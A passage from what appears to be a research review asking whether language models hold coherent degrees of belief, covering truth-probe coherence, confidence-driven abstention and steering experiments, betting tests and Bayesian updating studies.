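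The nine scores for a pair pass the coherence test if a single probability distribution over the possible states of $P$ and $x$ could produce all of them. The following invented example fails the test.

| Statement | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Given x, P" | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

"Given x, P" can be false only if $P$ is false, so its "false" score shouldn't exceed 0.05. The scores are incoherent, but a root-mean-square change of only about 0.006 across the nine scores is enough to make them coherent.

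In the actual data, for every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent. The median distance from coherence was only 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words.

### Almost coherent or almost never coherent

The tiny share of exactly coherent pairs is not strong evidence against credences, because small measurement errors could make even coherent credences fail the test. Two separately trained probes produced the scores, and the test allowed an error of only one hundred-millionth. The test was also especially hard to pass because the probe classified every $P$ as true. The "false" score for $P$ was often close to zero, and a slightly higher "false" score for "Given x, P" was enough to fail.

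The small distances are not strong evidence for credences either. Averaging over nine scores can hide a large error in one of them. For example, the "neither" score of "Given x, P" was too high in 68% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and subject. In those pairs, it exceeded its limit by an average of 0.05 to 0.32. The training labels also obey the laws being tested, so accurate probes would come close to coherence even if the model had no coherent credences. Swapping each "Given x, P" score with one from a different pair and measuring the distance again would be a useful comparison. If the distance hardly grew, the original result would mean little.

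Part of the incoherence comes from the probes, since a difference-of-means probe gave less coherent scores than sAwMIL did on the same models. A better probe might remove some of the incoherence that remains.

The test also covers only two statements at a time, so it can miss credences that are coherent for every pair but incoherent overall. Suppose a model is certain that A and B differ in truth value, that B and C differ, and that A and C differ. Any one of these beliefs could be true, but all three can't be, because at least two of the three statements must have the same truth value.

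### Stability under challenge

Dies and colleagues also tested whether stability predicts how models respond when challenged. They matched beliefs with nearly equal probe scores but different stability, and asked the model whether each statement was true or false. They then challenged its answer three times, for example by saying that they weren't convinced, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed from one step to the next. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.85, then to 0.90 and then to 0.80, the average change would be 0.083.

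In each subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models. But the differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. Of the 36 confidence intervals, 11 were entirely above zero, one was entirely below zero and 24 included zero.

The results are some evidence that the probes detect something related to the model's answers. But stability may just be a better measurement of how strongly the model holds a belief. Because a single score is noisy, the model could believe one statement more strongly than another even if both score 0.95. Stability is calculated from more than 1,000 further scores for each belief, so it could reveal that difference even if the model's other beliefs played no role. Dies and colleagues found that different models tend to have unusually stable beliefs in the same statements, which fits either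 explanation.

### Human incoherence

People's credences are also systematically incoherent. Li and colleagues summarise research showing that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities that cover every case add up to more than 1. People also sometimes judge a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares human judgments with GPT-4's and finds similar deviations in both.

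People have credences that aren't perfectly coherent, so incoherent probe scores don't show that a model lacks credences. Because human errors follow regular patterns, testing whether a simple distortion of coherent credences could explain all the scores may be more useful than counting violations of the laws of probability.

Suppose a probe reports every credence $p$ as $0.8p + 0.1$, like the person in the Bayesian Sampler example. Its scores for a statement and its negation would add up to 1. Its scores for three possibilities, exactly one of which is true, would add up to 1.1, and those for four would add up to 1.2. A researcher could estimate the distortion from questions with three possible answers and use it to predict the totals for questions with four. If the predictions were right across many subjects, coherent probabilities would be a good explanation of the scores, although those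 probabilities could still be an observer's estimates instead of the model's credences. If every subject or wording needed its own correction, the scores would be much harder to explain by a single set of credences.

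## Whether models act on their internal confidence

Coherent scores could reflect an observer's degrees of belief as easily as the model's, so researchers also need to test whether the model uses what the probe detects. If the score measures the model's degree of belief, changing the feature the probe detects should change what the model does, and the effect should depend on what is at stake.

### Decoding and use

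As in the observer argument, a probe can decode information that the model never uses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a possible case. A linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, although the model never answered truthfully when the prompt involved a rival. Steering the model slightly along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength tested. The paper concludes only that the truth was decodable. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar result for a trait it calls risk calibration, which a linear probe predicted well but steering didn't control.

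A failure to steer a model doesn't prove that it ignores the information, because the researchers may have shifted its activations in the wrong direction. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), this problem first appeared in 2023 in a method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. In that method, the difference between class means steered models towards truthful answers much better than the direction from logistic regression did. Marks and Tegmark also found that the difference between means steered better.

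Successful steering can also mislead, because a large enough push in any direction may damage a model's reasoning until it is only guessing. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning, and steering along the probes' directions often reversed the answer. Steering in perpendicular directions reversed fewer answers, but still a noticeable number. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect of steering along a probe's direction with the effect of steering along others.

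### From credence to choice

Suppose a right answer gains $R$ points, a wrong answer loses $L$, and silence earns $A$. A model with credence $c$ in its answer, which wants as many points as possible, should answer if

$$cR-(1-c)L>A,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad c>\frac{A+L}{R+L}$$

If a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses two and not answering scores zero, a model should answer only when its credence in the answer is above 2/3. A model with a credence of 0.8 should therefore answer. If not answering scores half a point, the threshold rises to 2.5/3, or about 0.83, and the same model should not answer.

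If a right answer scores one point and declining to answer scores zero, a model with credence $c$ in its answer should give it as long as the penalty for a mistake is below $c/(1-c)$, its odds of being right. At a credence of 0.8, for example, this threshold is 4 points. The logarithm of the threshold is the log-odds of the credence, so researchers can compare it directly with a linear probe's log-odds.

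A single choice shows only whether the credence is above or below one threshold, so researchers have to vary the stakes to find its value. They also have to assume that the model's choices are aimed at scoring points and aren't too random.

### Confidence and abstention in GPT-4o

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models follow such a rule. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and ran the experiment in four phases.

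In the first phase, models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it by temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to rate their confidence in words. Neither measure could reflect a decision to abstain, because the models couldn't yet abstain.

The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the 1,000 questions, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effects of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, and how easily a search could find relevant text.

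The researchers described GPT-4o's choices with a soft threshold:

$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(c-T)/\tau}}$$

The threshold $T$ was about 0.77, and $\tau$, which measures how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises, was 0.20. For a question of average difficulty, GPT-4o would therefore abstain 73% of the time at a confidence of 0.57, 50% at 0.77, and 27% at 0.97.

Confidence was the best predictor of abstention, but its pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one, was only 0.11. Abstaining didn't help GPT-4o much. It was right on 63.7% of all questions in the first phase and 69.1% of those it answered in the second. If its answers were otherwise the same in both phases, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

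The experiment gave similar results for Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results apply to models that abstain more often.

### Steering Gemma's confidence

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They computed a steering vector from questions that the model had answered correctly when it had the option to abstain. For each question, they calculated a confidence margin, which was the model's probability for the best answer minus its probability for abstaining. The steering vector was the average activation for 25 questions with high margins minus the average for 25 with low margins.

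They then steered the model at the last token of the prompt on 500 other questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between these extremes, so steering mainly changed how often the model answered.

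Steering could affect how often the model abstains by changing its confidence or by changing how much confidence it requires before it answers. The researchers tried to separate the two with a mediation analysis, which multiplies the effect of steering on an intermediate quantity by that quantity's effect on abstention. For shifts in confidence, the product was −0.55, or 67% of the total effect of −0.82. Changes in the required confidence accounted for another 26%.

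This analysis is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any single answer. The analysis measured confidence by the change in the gap between these same probabilities. It therefore shows mainly that steering changed Gemma's output by changing its output probabilities, which would also be true if steering had only made Gemma more reluctant to answer.

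The steering vector has the same ambiguity because the margin includes the probability of abstaining. The average probability of the best answer was 0.64 in the high-margin group and 0.29 in the low-margin group, but the average probability of abstaining also differed (0.12 and 0.27). The researchers took the vector from prompts that allowed abstaining, to match the setting where they used it. Steering with a vector from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would have given better evidence that confidence itself drives the choice.

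The researchers built the vector only from questions the model had answered correctly and didn't compare true statements with false ones, so the vector also wasn't a truth direction. The result shows that a direction related to confident answering affects behaviour, but not that a truth probe's direction does.

### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to silently estimate their chance of being right and to answer only if it was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase predicted whether it answered about as well as the threshold did.

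But GPT-4o didn't apply the thresholds as instructed. Leaving out a small effect of difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and to abstain was

$$T_{50}=1.80\times\text{confidence}-97.6$$

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, it should have answered at every threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. Below a confidence of about 54%, it usually abstained even when the threshold was zero.

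The researchers attribute such deviations to the model implicitly treating errors as worse than abstentions. Their measure of confidence may instead be on a different scale from the model's credence. If GPT-4o's credence is about 0.46 when the recalibrated token probability is 0.80, it may be following the instruction correctly. Researchers can't tell a cautious model from one with lower credences by its choices at different thresholds unless they have independent evidence of how it weighs errors against abstentions.

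The coefficient on confidence was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. A coefficient of 1 would mean that confidence and threshold counted equally. The wording of the instruction also mattered. Gemma hardly responded to the original, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%.

### Confidence and correctness in the same activation

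To see what the activations contained, the researchers trained linear probes at the last token before Gemma's answer in the first phase.

| What the probe predicted | Result |
|---|---|
| Recalibrated token probability of the chosen answer | 58% of variance explained |
| Confidence stated in words | 39% of variance explained |
| Whether the answer was right | AUROC of 0.59 |

The activation therefore contained much more information about Gemma's confidence than about its correctness. This isn't surprising for token probability, which the model computes from the activation at this token. The result for stated confidence is more informative because the model gave that rating in a separate prompt. The two confidence measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped predict abstention even after controlling for the other. The researchers conclude that both are incomplete measures of a richer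 internal state.

After the researchers accounted for both measures of confidence, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance. This supports the observer argument, since a probe trained on whether answers are right could be detecting traces of correctness that don't influence the model's choice. A probe trained on the model's own confidence would better predict when Gemma abstains, even though it would reproduce the model's mistakes.

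However, the probe found so little additional information about correctness that the test was unlikely to detect the model using it. Gemma's token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. On easier questions, where activations separate right answers from wrong ones much better, the model might use more of that information.

### Steering along truth directions

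Other experiments have steered models along directions closer to a truth probe's. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models are strongly sensitive to truth |
| Use | Steering along probe directions reliably changes behaviour |
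| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on varied data gives truth directions that are consistent across subjects |

The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, according to some standard philosophical accounts. One is minimal functionalism, which holds that a state is a belief if it plays the basic role of a belief.

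The steering result matters because the directions came from the probes themselves, which avoids the main gap in the abstention experiment. It is stronger evidence that models have something like beliefs than that a score of 0.8 is a credence of 0.8, because a model that stored only "true" or "false" could also change its behaviour when steered across the boundary. To establish degrees of belief, researchers would have to show that the effect varies with how strongly they steer the model and with the stakes.

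*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) reports a similar effect on the decision to retract an answer. Models retracted an answer only when their internal state indicated that it was wrong, and steering this state changed whether they retracted. The state often differed from what the models appeared to know when asked simple factual questions. A measure that matched the facts perfectly would therefore have predicted retractions poorly.

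*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) instead strengthened the representation of a belief that the model hadn't acted on. This moved the final decision in the intended direction significantly more than half the time. Like the other steering results, this shows that an internal state influences a choice, but not how strong the belief was.

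### When models ignore the stakes

We can infer a model's credences from its choices only if it responds to the stakes, and many models hardly do. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a mistake, so the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile ranged from 9% to 99%. Neither the models' stated confidence nor how often they abstained changed much with the penalty.

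On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 when the penalty for a wrong answer was at least 10 points. Penalties that large put the threshold for answering at 0.91 or higher, but the model's choices to answer or abstain agreed with the rule only 26% of the time. Applying the rule to its stated confidence would have raised its average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Telling models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

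One explanation is that the models' stated confidence wasn't their real credence, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But to justify answering nearly every question at a penalty of 100 points, their real credence would have to be above 0.99, on an exam where they were often wrong. Another explanation is that the models had moderate credences but weren't trying to maximize their score, or couldn't apply the rule.

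*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the last possibility by supplying the probability. Moon showed models their own answer, told them how likely it was to be correct, stated a threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 70%, for example, a model should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, 12 versions of four small open models scored 0.037 on average. These models could therefore have good credences and still fail every test based on stated thresholds.

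Moon also found that abstention can rise for reasons unrelated to confidence. Adding a line that told models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with this line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, one version made inconsistent choices on as many as 40% of questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one. A model that followed the rule with a fixed credence would not make such choices.

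Asking models how much to bet may reveal more about their confidence than asking them whether to answer. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their predictions. Predictions with bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those with very small bets were much less reliable. Betting hardly improved accuracy, but the size of the bet distinguished confident predictions from doubtful ones, which plain answers would not have done.

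### Whether stated probabilities could explain choices

Researchers can also test, without assuming what a model's preferences are, whether a number could be the degree of belief behind its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

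If the stated probability is the model's credence, it should meet two conditions. First, it should include everything the model's choice reveals about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 20 have it. Of the other 60, 10 have it. The disease is three times as common among the diagnosed patients, so the model's choices used information that the 30% left out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model should move towards choices that make more sense if the patient has the disease.

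Yamin and colleagues prove that an approximately rational agent with those credences and some set of preferences about the outcomes could have made the choices if and only if both conditions hold.

They tested four models on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and subject, though often by a small margin. Using the model's choice along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The second condition held strictly in nine combinations and was clearly violated in one. Models that did well on these tests didn't necessarily obey the laws of probability better, so a model's stated probabilities can guide its choices without being coherent.

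Researchers could put a truth probe's score through the same test, but passing would prove little. An oracle that gave 1 to every patient with the disease and 0 to every other patient would meet the first condition automatically, because the model's choice can't add any information about the disease once the truth is known. It would also meet the second if the model chose better than chance. Yamin and colleagues point out that training probes on labels brings in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret their scores as the model's beliefs. A better first condition for probes would be that neither the model's stated confidence nor its token probabilities help predict its choice once the score is known. If either does, the score leaves out something that influences the choice.

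### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides the best behavioural evidence that models have credences. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether players in the game Werewolf were secretly werewolves, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

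Three questions asked how likely the event was, and one asked for a simple decision. The other 12 described the same four decisions in three ways. For example, the model might be told to screen a patient for kidney disease if the probability is at least one in three, told that missing the disease is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offered a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. All three set the threshold at one in three, so a model with a credence of 0.25 should say no each time. If the ratio is 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the same model should say yes each time.

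Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 lay behind all the answers about a case:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes to question } j)}{P(\text{no to question } j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of three subjects, or two of three ways of describing the decision, and tested it on the third. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate.

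In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined in detail, also came closest to applying the stated thresholds. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models may have degrees of belief, but not in the form of probabilities.

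These results seem to conflict with the studies in which models ignored the stakes. Part of the difference is that Moon's models were small and therefore less capable. The tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, players and experiments, while the other studies asked models to doubt their own answers. Training may have given models a strong habit of answering.

An interpretationist would count a hidden number that predicts so many choices as good evidence of belief. Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that predictability alone isn't enough, because a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. Its behaviour must be predictable in the way a roughly rational believer's is. The formula includes part of this condition, because it requires a model to say yes more often as $z$ rises.

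A mentalist would want to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to $z$. The prompts told models to write out their reasoning before choosing, so a model might write that the risk is about 12%, then read this figure back from its own text and compare it with the threshold. In a further test of two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities they stated for the same case depended on which line of reasoning they had followed. A probe applied before the model starts reasoning could therefore miss much of what determines its choice.

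### Predictable choices and mistaken reasons

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) describe a more modest pattern, which they call *superficial beliefs*. They asked models to choose between options with four attributes, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients took them. They estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute from its choices on 400 problems, then used these weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems.

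The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, so the choices weren't arbitrary. But the attribute a model named as most important had the most influence in the fitted formula only 61% of the time. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named the replacement. Freedman and Toni conclude that models act on stable priorities but have limited ability to report them.

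Part of the mismatch may come from the formula, which got a fifth of the choices wrong and must pick one attribute even when two matter almost equally. The study also concerns priorities, which are closer to desires than to credences, so it doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder's result. But it suggests that a formula can predict a model's choices well even if the formula's quantities don't match the model's own account of those choices. Neither the formula nor the account has to match a feature of the model's activations.

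### Connecting a probe's score to choices

An experiment on truth probes could combine these methods. Researchers would first supply models with probabilities, as Moon did, and keep only the models that apply thresholds correctly. They would then train a truth probe on statements about other topics and, without mentioning any stakes, record its log-odds for new statements such as "Tashkent is in Uzbekistan".

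In separate prompts, researchers would offer the model a bet that gains one point if the statement is true and loses $L$ points if it is false. The model would choose without writing out its reasoning. They would vary $L$ and the wording of the bet to find the highest penalty the model accepts for each statement. The logarithm of that penalty should equal the log-odds of the model's credence. The most informative statements would be those that the model gets wrong.

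| Relation between the probe's log-odds and the logarithm of the highest accepted penalty | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Equal, including on the model's mistakes | The score is on the same scale as the credence behind the choices |
| A straight line with a different slope or constant | The score tracks the credence but needs converting, or the model values gains and losses differently |
| A clear relation only where the model is right | The probe tracks the truth |
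| No relation | The probe detects something that doesn't guide these choices |

The researchers would then steer the model. Suppose its credence that Tashkent is in Uzbekistan is 0.8, so it accepts penalties of up to 4 points. Steering that lowers the probe's log-odds by 1.39 should reduce the credence to 0.5 and the highest accepted penalty to 1 point. They should try both the logistic and the difference-of-means directions.

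In the experiment on Gemma, also offering bets against the statement would show whether the push lowers the model's credence or only makes it more reluctant to bet. At a credence of 0.8, the model should accept a penalty of at most 0.25 points on a bet that Tashkent isn't in Uzbekistan. If the push lowers its credence to 0.5, this limit should rise to 1 point. If the push only makes the model more reluctant to bet, the limits for bets on and against the statement should both fall. A push of the same size in a perpendicular direction should barely change either limit.

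## Whether internal degrees of belief respond correctly to evidence

Steering changes a model's activations directly, whereas in ordinary use they change in response to new text in the prompt. If that text contains evidence about a statement, and the probe's score measures the model's degree of belief in the statement, the score should move by the amount the evidence warrants.

### Evidence on the log-odds scale

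Bayes' rule is a sum on the log-odds scale, the scale used in the earlier formula for a probe's score. The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the strength of the evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability if the statement is true to its probability if the statement is false. A woman with a credence of 0.3 in a statement has odds of 3:7. Evidence that is three times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false raises her odds to 9:7 and her credence to 0.56. Her log-odds rise by ln 3, or about 1.10. The same evidence would raise a credence of 0.9 only to 0.96, and one of 0.01 only to 0.03, but the log-odds would still rise by 1.10.

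To test a probe, a researcher can record its log-odds for many statements, add equally strong evidence for each one to the prompt, and record the log-odds again. If the model updates correctly, plotting the new values against the old ones should give a line with a slope of 1, shifted up by the strength of the evidence. The slope should be 1 even if the probe's scale is wrong, because doubling the weights doubles both values. But noise in the first readings lowers the slope. If half their variance is random error, even a perfect updater will show a slope of about 0.5, so the researcher should average over several wordings of each statement.

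A person's credence should also have the martingale property, meaning that it equals the average credence she expects to have later. The woman with a credence of 0.3 is about to hear from a witness who is right 75% of the time. By her own estimate, the chance that he calls the statement true is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4. If he does, her credence will rise to 0.5625, and otherwise it will fall to 0.125. The average is 0.4 × 0.5625 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.3. If she expected her credence to rise on average, she should raise it now.

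Unlike the slope, the martingale property depends on the scale. A probe that doubled her log-odds would return 0.16 before the witness spoke and either 0.62 or 0.02 afterwards. The expected score afterwards is 0.26, so the score would rise on average even though her credence would not.

*Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the direction of its update, and treats predictable updates as a sign of entrenchment. But an outsider can sometimes predict the updates of a perfect Bayesian. If only 70% of the statements to which a model assigns 90% credence are true, real evidence will lower its credences in them on average. The martingale property requires only that updates average to zero under the model's own probabilities, so researchers have to separate bad updating from initial overconfidence.

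### Hidden states with a known posterior

Researchers usually don't know what credence a model should have after reading some text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small transformers on hidden Markov models, random processes whose hidden states determine what they produce.

In one of their examples, a process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1 with equal probability), and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle she is gives each position a credence of 1/3. If she sees a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so her credence that the random digit comes next is 2/3. If she sees a 0 followed by a 1, she can be certain that the random digit comes next. Her prediction for that digit is 50:50, as it was before she saw anything,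 although she now knows the hidden state (the position in the cycle).

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two other processes and calculated the ideal observer's posterior, meaning her credences in the hidden states after each sequence. A linear regression on the residual stream recovered these posteriors accurately on new sequences, but failed when the researchers shuffled which posterior went with which sequence. In one process, many posteriors lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between posteriors (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between predictions (0.31), so the transformer kept information useful only for later predictions. For this process, the regression needed the activations of all layers together, whereas most truth probes use one layer.

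This experiment didn't test whether the transformer used the posteriors to update. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how it could update. Bayes' rule processes tokens one at a time, but attention processes earlier tokens in parallel, and this constraint distorts the posteriors in the intermediate layers.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the result to six ordinary language models. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, chosen partly because the language models could predict them well. Late in the sequences, a linear regression on the activations explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the ideal posteriors. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation that encoded the posterior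 with an unrelated posterior, the models' predictions became much worse, which suggests that the models use it. But the models' predictions were typically only about as good as those of an observer who remembers just the last four or so letters, and the activations contained enough information to make better ones.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a model learned from more natural text, whose wording depended on a hidden variable with eight states. The model's residual stream contained a noisy version of the ideal posterior over those states.

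These results do not show that models have credences in factual statements that respond correctly to evidence. Shai and colleagues could fit their regression to the correct posterior probability, such as 2/3, but researchers can label "Tashkent is in Uzbekistan" only as true or false. Balcells and colleagues also fitted a new regression to each sequence, whereas a truth probe has to work across subjects.

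The hidden variable that a model tracks may also be what the writer is likely to say rather than what is true. Training to predict text rewards a model for tracking whatever determines the next token, and a city's location affects text only through what people write about it. If a writer has put several Uzbek cities in Kazakhstan, an accurate model should predict that the writer will put Tashkent there too. A model could correctly update its prediction of what the writer will say without lowering its degree of belief that Tashkent is in Uzbekistan.

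### Models trained to answer like a Bayesian

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for credences in a task closer to ordinary use. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which flight the user preferred. The user gives fixed weights to departure time, duration, stops and price, but the assistant doesn't know these weights. An ideal Bayesian starts with a credence in each possible set of weights and updates these credences after every choice.

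Without extra training, Gemma 2 9B agreed with the ideal Bayesian at a rate near the 33% expected by chance. A version trained to copy the ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed with it 84% of the time, and a version trained to predict the user's actual choices agreed with it 69% of the time.

Linear probes could recover the ideal Bayesian's credences from the two trained versions, starting in layers 15 to 25 of 42. The table gives the divergence between the probe's output and the ideal credences before and after the last update, where 0 is a perfect match. It gives a correlation for the change in credence, which was probed using the difference between the activations after two successive rounds.

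| What the probe recovered | Bayes-trained | Choice-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Credences before the update (divergence) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Credences after the update (divergence) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Change in credence (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that these probes can't show whether a model uses the credences when it recommends a flight. The observer argument also applies, because the labels came from the ideal Bayesian. The model's recommendations weren't measurably closer to the ideal ones where the probe matched the ideal credences better.

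They therefore changed the model's activations. For each feature, such as price, they averaged the activations from cases where the ideal Bayesian was most confident of the user's preference, and blended in this average. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayes-trained version scored 0.77 and the choice-trained version 0.52, where chance is about 0.5. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

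This is good evidence that the Bayes-trained model partly uses what the probes detect. In the choice-trained version, however, the probes recovered credences that the model hardly seemed to use. Even in the Bayes-trained version, the edits stopped working in the upper layers, although probes could still recover the credences there. Changing a single token at a single layer had no effect. The edits also inserted strong preferences, so they don't show that the model responds correctly to small differences in credence.

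### Updating in models' answers

Most other evidence about updating comes from models' answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the slope from the test above. They recorded the probability a model gave a candidate answer, then showed the model a message proposing that answer. For example, the message might be a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. A Bayesian's slope would be 1, but the slopes of nine models on arithmetic problems ranged from 0.20 to 0.65.

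A slope this low means the models gave too little weight to their prior credences, which can reverse the effect of evidence. With a slope of 0.4, evidence that should triple the odds raises a credence of 0.3 to 0.68 instead of 0.56, but lowers a credence of 0.9 to 0.88.

On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. In a Llama model, a linear direction represented the result of the check, but steering along it hardly changed the answer. In a Gemma model, similar steering did change the answer.

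Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and recorded the probability it assigned to the answer "diabetic", then revealed the rest and recorded it again. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. The typical gap between the model's second probability and the calculated one ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

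Some of this gap may come from the models' poor estimates of how likely the measurements were. But in every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, and this comparison doesn't depend on those estimates.

The models also did not always act on their measured beliefs. When Pal and colleagues showed them the odds on a prediction market, no model bet on the side its own probability favoured in more than 79% of cases. A model with a credence of 0.7 could reasonably lower it towards a market price of 0.4, but the price alone gives it no reason to go below 0.4 and bet against the event.

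Several studies find that larger models update better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports this for models trained only to predict text. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports it for conversations with models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, whose updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models generally violate Bayes' rule. Larger updates also aren't necessarily better. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), 16 pieces of evidence multiplied the odds of the true outcome by an average of about 2.7 for a Qwen3 model and 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, but the Qwen3 model had the worst Brier score of all the models.

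### Belief drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models' predictions satisfy the martingale property and found violations on artificial tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the property on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible.

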